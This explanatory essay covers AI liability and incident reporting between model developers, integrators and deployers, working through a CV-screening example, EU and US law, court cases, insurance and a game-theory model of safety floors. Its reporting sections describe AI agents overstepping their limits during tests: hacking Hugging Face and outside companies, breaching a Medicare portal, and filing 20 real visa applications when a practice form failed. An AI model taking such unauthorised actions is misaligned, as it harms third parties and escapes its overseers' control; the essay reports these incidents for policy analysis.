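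On 4 November 2025, the European Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The form states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice have promised to send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

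OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that the Office found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. They doubt that OpenAI had to report the attack, since it killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and arguably caused none of the other harms in the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack was reportable but future incidents may not be. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but aren't binding.

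*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was also investigating Anthropic, whose models had hacked outside organisations during tests. By late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had asked both companies for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

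If the developer found that its model marked down older applicants, it could argue that Article 55 does not cover the finding until the bias harms someone. The developer's knowledge would not trigger the integrator's 15-day reporting deadline either. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. For hiring, a duty to warn integrators directly would be more useful, because they could then stop using the model before it scored more applicants.

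### American deadlines and the warning of 9 October

Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that US federal law imposes no general duty to report dangerous AI behaviour. Companies must instead work out whether an incident falls under an existing law.

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Companies listed on a stock exchange | A cyber incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it does |
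| State data breach laws | Companies that expose certain personal data | The breach | Varies by state |
| California | Developers of the most advanced models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Developers of the most advanced models | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours |

California's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk. According to GovAI, state officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet this definition. Fischer and Presta found that no escape by an AI agent so far had clearly met it.

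Companies have therefore largely chosen when to disclose incidents. Fischer and Presta report that after one of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, OpenAI waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public almost two months later, when a newspaper asked.

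In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications on a live US government website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The State Department processed none of the applications.

On 9 October, President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that "companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes its warning that it would not tolerate delays. The task force called disclosure a national security obligation. But its statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic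 disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). A task force cannot create a legal duty just by announcing one, so a developer that ignored the warning would probably have broken the law only if another rule required it to report.

The task force then put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary advice on responding to incidents. On 12 November, the task force changed its approach. Officials urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months, because fear of punishment could stop companies from sharing information (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*).

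None of these American rules would require anyone to report the applicant's low score. If a federal agency used the tool, the GSA's draft clause, which requires notice within 72 hours, could apply to some incidents, but the retailer has no such clause.

### When a company answers for what its AI says

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

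British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected this argument. It found Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and said the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded the customer about C$650 in damages, and the airline said it would comply. The decision does not bind other courts, but it has become the standard example of why a deployer cannot blame its AI.

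In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Google had argued that users can check the information and know not to trust AI blindly. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier, writing that month, implied that the ruling could still be overturned. He thinks it was right, because a company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes, and using a machine instead should not remove that liability.

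Each company published its false statement itself. The customer in *Moffatt* also relied on what the chatbot told him, whereas the rejected applicant never saw her score. The two rulings therefore support the general idea that the retailer is responsible for its tools, but the applicant would need a different legal claim, most likely discrimination. Google also built the AI that wrote its summaries, so the German court did not have to decide how to divide responsibility between a developer and its customer.

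### Claims against the suppliers

*Mobley v. Workday* is the closest to the applicant's case because it concerns a hiring tool. Derek Mobley was rejected for every one of the more than 100 jobs he applied for with employers that used Workday's recruitment software. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was a software supplier and did not make the hiring decisions.

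On 12 July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed Mobley to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. He said the employers had let its software reject some applicants and advance others, which was traditionally part of their own role. In May 2025, the judge let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminated.

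If other courts accept this theory, the applicant could sue the integrator as well as the retailer. The theory would be harder to extend to the developer, because the retailer delegated its screening to the integrator's tool, not to the general-purpose model behind it.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the maker of a chatbot app, its founders and Google after the death of her 14-year-old son. In 2025, a federal judge treated the app as a product under product liability law and allowed claims for wrongful death, negligence and defective design to proceed. The judge also let the mother pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties later settled, according to The AI Downside's *When an AI Tool Harms You, Who’s Actually Liable?* (2026), so no court decided whether the companies were liable. The component claim is the most relevant to API customers,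 since it could apply to a company that supplies the model inside someone else's product.

California's case against OpenAI is at its earliest stage. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but disclosed only 27 publicly.

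The state relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a claim for interference with rights that the whole community shares. It wants court orders, the surrender of profits and up to $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted only 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation each, the penalties would come to at most $265,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, perhaps by the number of people misled. The court orders would probably matter more, because they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

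OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations. The case concerns testing and public statements, so even a win for California would not establish that a developer must compensate someone harmed by a customer's product.

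### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product even when customers reach it over the internet. Liability is strict, so an injured person does not have to prove carelessness, but they must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage.

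The directive compensates for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not for discrimination or purely financial loss. The CV tool is therefore a poor example here, because few rejected applicants could show something like a diagnosed illness.

The app that recommends skin treatments fits much better. Suppose a patient in the EU uses a new version in 2027, the model misreads a photograph, and the app recommends a cream that burns the patient's face. The patient can sue the app's maker as the manufacturer. If a defect in the model made the app defective, the patient can also sue the model's developer as the manufacturer of a component, since the directive's definition of a component includes software connected to the product with the manufacturer's consent.

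Each company is then liable for the full amount. If a court awards €200,000 and the app's maker can pay only €50,000, the patient can collect the other €150,000 from the developer. The companies can divide the amount between themselves afterwards.

The developer has a defence if the app's design is at fault, for example because the app shrinks photographs until a rash can't be seen. The developer would probably also argue that a general-purpose model can be good enough for general use without being accurate at dermatology. Courts must judge a product by the safety people are entitled to expect, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use and, as Blycha and colleagues note, its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. They have not yet settled how this test applies to a model with thousands of uses.

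The directive also helps the patient prove the claim. If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has, while protecting trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The defendant can try to disprove the presumption.

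If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only need to show that a defect was likely, or that it likely caused the harm. This could help when nobody outside the developer can inspect the model. But a defendant only has to disclose the evidence it has, and the app's maker doesn't have the developer's internal tests, so a patient who wants them should sue the developer too.

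A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered more of the applicant's case. The Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission cited discrimination by a recruitment system as an example of a claim the directive would make easier. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, when member states and Parliament were far from agreement.

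The recent escapes by AI agents have renewed interest in the idea. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses calls by several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, to close the gaps. Reviving the 2022 proposal would help the applicant get evidence, but she would still have to find out that AI had scored her CV.

### Liability caps, indemnities and insurance

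Developers' contracts limit what customers can recover. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its liability at $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater, and exclude indirect losses, according to The AI Downside. Contracts with businesses commonly use a similar formula. A cap tied to fees gives very little protection to an integrator that pays two cents to score a CV and can then face a discrimination claim costing thousands of dollars.

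Suppose the integrator has 50 clients like the retailer and pays the developer $20,000 a year, which is also the cap on the developer's liability. A court finds that the model's bias against older applicants led the retailer to discriminate, and orders the retailer to pay a group of those applicants $300,000. The integrator had promised to indemnify the retailer in full, so it covers the $300,000 and recovers at most $20,000 from the developer.

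If the integrator has only $100,000 of its own, the retailer gets $120,000 and pays the remaining $180,000 itself. The applicants can still collect the full $300,000 from the retailer. They never agreed to the cap, and a contract between two companies cannot take away a third person's right to sue. The Product Liability Directive bars companies from using contract terms to limit their liability to an injured person. Consumers who did accept a cap may be able to challenge it, since courts can strike down unfair terms under UK and EU law.

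Some developers indemnify their customers, but usually against claims that a model's output infringes copyright, not claims that it treats applicants unfairly. A developer's terms may even require the integrator to cover the developer's losses if someone sues over the integrator's product. The integrator should check the terms before promising the retailer anything.

Liability insurance may not cover harm caused by AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers refuse claims under general liability policies for injury or damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that removes cover for almost any use of AI from several kinds of policy, including those for professional errors.

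Claims over biased hiring usually fall under separate employment practices insurance, so an exclusion in the retailer's general policy may not matter here. The integrator is more exposed, because it would normally rely on professional errors cover. The retailer should ask to see the integrator's policy, including the exclusions, before it relies on the indemnity.

### The rejected applicant's claim

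Suppose the applicant with the score of 41 lives in the United States and learns from a former colleague, two months after the refusal, that the retailer uses AI. By then the developer's log is gone. Before suing for age discrimination under federal law, she generally has to file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission within 180 or 300 days of the refusal, depending on the state. The developer could retire the model version before that deadline.

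Her lawyer should therefore write to the retailer and the integrator at once, asking them to preserve the CV, the prompt, the score and the recruiter's decision. The letter should also ask the integrator to run the tests with and without her graduation date while the developer still runs the model. The integrator has a reason to refuse, because the results could be used against it. If she sues, a court can order the companies to hand over records, but the integrator cannot run the tests once the developer has shut the model down.

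One applicant's score is weak evidence of discrimination. She would need the retailer's figures for other applicants, such as a shortlisting rate of 30% for those under 40 and 21% for those over 40. The retailer might reply that the older group had less relevant experience. Tests that change only the dates on hundreds of CVs would be better evidence on that point than an argument about how the model works.

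If she proves that the tool disadvantaged older applicants, the likely result depends on the cause.

| Cause | Best evidence | Who would answer to her | Who would probably bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer told the tool to prefer recent graduates | The retailer's settings | The retailer | The retailer |
| The integrator's prompt rewarded "digital natives" | The integrator's log | The retailer, and perhaps the integrator as its agent | The integrator, if it gave an indemnity and can pay |
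| The model marked down older graduation dates | Tests that change only the dates | The retailer, and perhaps the integrator as its agent | The integrator or the retailer, because of the developer's cap |

In the last case, the developer could pay the least even if it made the most serious mistake. She could try to sue the developer directly, but none of the rulings above establishes that the developer of a general-purpose model is liable for a customer's hiring decision.

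In the EU she would have less to prove against the retailer. If she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, such as the gap in shortlisting rates, the retailer has to prove that it did not discriminate. She has no general right to its hiring records, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that a court may take an employer's refusal to share information into account. Article 86 of the AI Act will also let her ask the retailer to explain the tool's role in a decision that significantly affects her.

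If the software had scrambled her CV at random, she would probably lose her case in either place. Employers are generally free to make poor hiring decisions as long as they do not discriminate. A tool that wrongly rejected 400 qualified people a year without favouring any group could therefore create almost no liability.

### Liability in place of new rules

Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Relying on liability has advantages. Courts can apply general duties to a product that no legislator foresaw, and companies can choose how to make it safe. Firms that cause no harm avoid regulatory paperwork, and damages go to the people who were hurt. Schneier says that letting companies blame their AI would reward them for replacing accountable professionals with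 it.

The existing law is uncertain. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. The main US law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission, which Fischer and Presta think is hard to apply to an agent acting on its own. Prosecutors could instead argue that the company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct, according to Merken and Scarcella, but courts would have to accept that argument.

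New liability rules, such as those in the draft SAFE AI Act, could settle some of these questions. Several US senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could deter deployers from using agents at all if the law gives them no practical way to manage and insure the risk.

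Clearer liability would still do little for most rejected applicants. Suppose the CV tool denies 40 older applicants a year a fair chance at a job, and one of them sues and wins $50,000. The other 39 get nothing, and most never learn that they had a claim. Liability works better for a burned patient, because the injury is obvious, the loss is large and a doctor can document it.

Lawsuits also depend on evidence that no one can create after the event. A rule that requires logs gives the patient evidence to show the court, and a safety standard gives the court something to measure the product against. The Product Liability Directive combines safety rules with liability by presuming that a product is defective if it broke a safety rule. In hiring, victims rarely know they were harmed, so protecting them has to depend more on rules than on lawsuits.

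Incident reporting and legal liability conflict when a company has to report its own mistake, because the report may help someone sue it. GovAI suggests testing safe harbours that protect companies from some consequences if they report early and candidly. The White House's proposal to limit regulatory liability has a similar purpose, but a limit that also covered companies that hid incidents would remove a reason to report. A better arrangement would let injured people claim compensation but reduce the regulator's fine for companies that report promptly.

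## How a duty on one firm changes the effort of the other

A rule that makes one firm responsible for safety can change what the other firms do. If the law requires the integrator to make the CV tool fair, the developer might test its model more thoroughly to keep the integrator as a customer, or it might do less and leave the problem to the integrator. Legislators often choose to regulate the firm best placed to prevent the harm, but they can't tell from this how the other firms will respond.

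### Control, foresight, profit and cost

Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) allocates duties by four principles: control over the risk, ability to foresee it, benefit from the AI, and capability to act. Economists put more weight on cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Shavell's 1987 analysis of accident law, which holds that liability should fall on the party that can reduce the expected harm most cheaply.

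Two faults in how the CV tool works and is used show how far these principles agree. First, the base model penalizes age by giving lower scores to people who graduated long ago. Second, the retailer rejects everyone who scores below 60 without reading their CVs, although the integrator's instructions require a recruiter to read each one.

| Question | Age penalty in the base model | Unread rejections |
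|---|---|---|
| Who controls the risk? | The developer, through training | The retailer, and the integrator through the design of the software |
| Who can foresee it? | The developer in general terms, the integrator for hiring | The integrator and the retailer |
| Who profits? | All three firms | Mainly the retailer, which saves recruiters' time |
| Who can prevent it most cheaply? | The integrator can find it cheaply, but the developer can repair it for every customer at once | The retailer, or the integrator by blocking rejections until someone opens the CV |

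For the unread rejections, every answer supports placing the duty on the downstream firm. Responsibility for the age penalty is harder to assign because the integrator can find it most cheaply, by changing graduation dates, but cannot retrain the model to repair it. It makes sense to require the integrator to test for the penalty and the developer to investigate and repair what the integrator reports.

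The principle of foresight protects developers more than the other principles do. Wang and colleagues note that the law rarely holds people liable for harm they could not foresee, and that nobody blames telephone makers for crimes planned over the phone. They still would not exempt developers, which keep control of the core components and have great market power.

Under US product liability law, a component supplier is generally liable only if the component itself is defective or the supplier played a substantial part in integrating it. Wang and colleagues doubt that courts can apply this rule neatly to AI, because fine-tuning and integration change how the component behaves. For example, if the model marks down older applicants only when the prompt asks for "recent experience", both firms have contributed to the fault.

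*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes holding the developer responsible for a model's basic capabilities, tendencies and known failures, and the interface designer responsible for their own choices. In one example, a designer stops a chatbot from remembering earlier messages, so it fails to connect a prompt about a school shooting with later searches for a particular school and local gun shops. Responsibility then shifts towards the designer. By the same reasoning, an integrator whose software drops the second page of a CV should be responsible for the resulting score.

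NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a US government report, concluded that developers and deployers should both be accountable. An economic reason to agree is that where several firms can each reduce a harm, any firm that bears none of its cost will invest too little in preventing it, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns.

### The players, their choices and their profits

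A weak rule on one firm can make the product less safe than no rule at all, according to Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. PNAS published the study on 20 July 2026 (Yildirim, 2026, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*). Laufer and colleagues use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to model a company that makes a general-purpose AI model (here, the developer) and a specialist that adapts it for one market (the integrator).

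The game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer's model, the finished product or both.
2. The developer decides how much to invest in its model's safety and performance, or stays out of the market.
3. The integrator sees the result and decides how much to add, or stays out.
4. The product goes on sale and the firms divide the revenue in fixed shares.

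If either firm stays out, both earn nothing. Laufer and colleagues compare the developer's model to a base camp from which the integrator climbs further.

Let *b* be the safety of the developer's model and *s* the safety of the finished product. Leaving performance aside, the profits are

Developer's profit = δ*rs* − c₀*b*²

Integrator's profit = (1 − δ)*rs* − c₁(*s* − *b*)²

where δ is the developer's share of the revenue, *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the two firms' costs. Because costs rise with the square of the effort, doing twice as much costs four times as much. Performance adds similar terms. A further term covers cases where work on safety makes work on performance cheaper or dearer.

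Laufer and colleagues predict what the firms will do by working backwards from the last move. In their basic example, the firms split the revenue equally, *r* and both costs equal 1, and safety and performance do not affect each other, so safety can be analysed separately. Each firm also earns 0.1875 from performance in all the cases below.

Without a rule, each extra unit of safety brings the integrator half a unit of revenue. The integrator earns most by adding 0.25, whatever the developer has done, because any further effort would cost more than it brings in. The developer knows this, faces the same trade-off, and also chooses 0.25. The product's safety level is therefore 0.50, and each firm earns 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875 from safety.

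### A weak floor on the integrator

Suppose the regulator now requires the finished product to reach 0.49 and sets no floor for the developer. The product already reaches 0.50, but the developer now knows that the integrator must make up any shortfall to sell it.

If the developer does nothing for safety, the integrator has to supply the whole 0.49. The integrator's share of the revenue is 0.245 and its cost is 0.49² = 0.2401, so it earns 0.0049 from safety and stays in the market. The developer earns 0.245 at no cost, more than the 0.1875 it earned before. It therefore cuts its effort from 0.25 to zero, while the integrator raises its own from 0.25 to 0.49. The product is slightly less safe than it was without a rule.

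A lower floor can reduce safety more. The developer gains by doing nothing whenever half the floor exceeds 0.1875, so whenever the floor is above 0.375. A floor of 0.38 would therefore reduce safety from 0.50 to 0.38, almost a quarter, while a floor of 0.37 would change nothing.

In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers may relax their own checks because they expect the restaurants to catch any problem.

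The headline of Yildirim's article is broader than the finding. "Weak" here means a floor no higher than the level the firms would reach anyway. In this game, a floor on the developer alone never backfires.

### Floors on both firms

The table works through the same example under several rules. Effort means the safety each firm contributes, and the profits are from safety only.

| Floor on the developer's model | Floor on the product | Developer's effort | Integrator's effort | Final safety | Developer's profit | Integrator's profit |
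|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.300 | −0.060 |
| 0.30 | None | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.215 | 0.103 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

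With floors of 0.30 and 0.60, the product is safer and both firms earn more than without a rule. The firms could have agreed to these levels themselves, but neither could trust the agreement. Once the developer had invested 0.30, the integrator would earn most by adding only its usual 0.25. The developer can foresee this, so it has no reason to invest the extra 0.05. The floors make such an agreement binding on both firms, which is why Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device.

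A floor of 0.60 on the product alone achieves the same safety but doubles the total cost, from 0.18 to 0.36, because one firm does all the safety work. The integrator loses money on safety and stays only because it earns enough from performance.

Regulating both firms is not enough if the floors are too low. With floors of 0.10 and 0.45, the developer still cuts its effort and the product is less safe than without a rule. In this example, floors of 0.50 and 1.00 give the highest combined profit. Raising them to 0.75 and 1.50 leaves each firm with the profit it had before regulation, and much stricter floors would drive the firms out of the market.

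The same reasoning could explain why some companies ask for regulation. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a separate study in which rival AI firms may support common rules because the rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Those firms restrain their competitors, whereas the developer and the integrator here restrain each other.

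### How widely the result holds

A weak floor on the integrator can backfire with numbers other than those in this example. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor will do so whenever costs follow the squared pattern and both firms would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. This holds whether safety work lowers the cost of performance, leaves it unchanged or raises it moderately. The proof that both firms can gain from regulation covers fewer cases. If safety and performance strongly reinforce each other, the market may already reward the extra effort, and a stricter rule may not raise profits.

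A floor can backfire even when the firms renegotiate their shares of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 games with different floors and shares, and let the firms agree on a share after learning of the rule but before investing. Some floors backfired under all three ways of reaching agreement, which maximised the firms' combined profit, the product of their profits or the smaller of the two profits.

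The proofs cover one developer and one integrator. In an illustration with three specialist integrators under the same safety floor, safety fell in all three markets. Laufer and colleagues leave competition between integrators to later work.

### What changes for an API customer

API developers usually charge per request instead of taking a share of the customer's revenue. Suppose the retailer pays the integrator $10,000 a year, of which $400 goes to the developer. If that payment worked like a 4% share, then without a rule the developer would contribute only 0.02 to the product's safety and the integrator 0.48. A floor on the integrator would at worst reduce safety from 0.50 to about 0.49, because the developer has so little effort to withdraw.

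A weak rule that covered only hiring tools would probably not change a large developer's behaviour much. A weak rule that covered everyone who builds on its model could matter more, because the developer might then expect thousands of customers to make up for cuts in its own safety effort.

The game also measures safety on a single scale, so the integrator can replace any work the developer leaves undone. For the CV tool, the integrator can do some of that work, such as checking scores, but it can't remove an age penalty from the weights. If safety work cost the integrator 25 times as much as in the example, a floor of 0.40 on the product alone would make the developer raise its effort from 0.25 to about 0.27, because otherwise the integrator would leave the market and the developer would lose its revenue. Banking supervisors rely on similar pressure when they demand evidence that a bank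 can get only from its supplier.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so an integrator that works on performance may undo some of the developer's safety work. Another assumption, that the integrator can only maintain or improve the safety of the developer's model, therefore does not always hold. A floor on the developer's model would not prevent this loss of safety, which is a reason to keep a floor on the finished product as well.

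### When the integrator cannot see the developer's effort

In the game, the integrator knows how safe the developer's model is before starting work, but an API customer sees only the model's outputs. If the example is reworked for an integrator that cannot see the developer's effort, the result depends on what buyers can see.

Suppose buyers can tell how safe the finished product is and pay accordingly. Under the floor of 0.49, the developer no longer gains by secretly cutting its effort. The integrator would not notice the cut, so it would not make up the difference, and the revenue that both firms share would fall. Each firm goes back to contributing 0.25, and the weak floor does no harm.

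If buyers cannot see the fault either, the developer earns nothing by preventing it. An age penalty might stay in the model for years because rejected applicants rarely learn their scores. The integrator could add its usual 0.25 and believe the product had reached 0.50 when it had reached only 0.25. A floor on the developer, unlike one on the integrator, would give the developer a reason to do more, but only if an auditor or regulator had enough access to check compliance.

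The CV tool falls between these cases. The integrator can find common faults by testing, so the developer may leave those faults to the integrator. Rare faults are more likely to remain, because the integrator's tests miss them and the developer gets no reward for removing them. A duty on the developer is therefore most useful for faults that customers cannot find themselves.

Paying for results can help when effort is hidden. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) derives the best contract that ties payment to results for a buyer who cannot see which model a supplier uses or how much computation it spends. In simulations, both sides moved towards the behaviour the theory predicted, but the tests used questions with known answers, and the theory assumes that checking is free. A retailer has no known right answer for who should have got the job, so it could tie payment to measurable errors,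 such as scores that change with the applicant's name, but not to the quality of every ranking.

The retailer can shift work too, although the game does not model this. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as a deployer's share of the harm falls towards zero, so does its checking. Each deployer pays for its own checks, while others benefit from the tools and knowledge those checks produce. If rejected applicants rarely sue, the retailer has little financial reason to look for unfair scores, and it may look even less once the integrator is legally required to look for them.

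### Evidence outside the theory

The numbers above come from an invented market, and nobody has shown that a real developer would respond the same way. Laufer wrote in Fast Company Middle East that the game does not measure any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best. He and his colleagues chose a mathematical approach partly because they thought testing each form of regulation in practice would be prohibitive.

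Developers assign some safety work to their customers, such as arranging human review of certain decisions. This doesn't show that a rule on customers made a developer cut its own effort. To show that, researchers would need to know what the developer spent on relevant tests before and after the rule, and what it would have spent without the rule.

The EU's duties for hiring tools may provide a partial test when they begin in December 2027. Researchers could check whether developers test less for hiring bias as integrators do more, and compare this with changes in testing for uses that the new duties do not cover. They would need the developers' internal records, because published reports could become shorter while the testing stayed the same. New models and other laws would also affect the results.

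For hiring bias, the AI Act comes closer to setting a minimum standard for the integrator alone, because the developer has no duty to test how fairly its model ranks CVs. Regulators could reduce the risk that such a standard backfires by requiring developers that allow hiring uses to test for common biases and give integrators the results. Integrators would still have to test the finished tool. The standard for developers should require at least as much as they already do.
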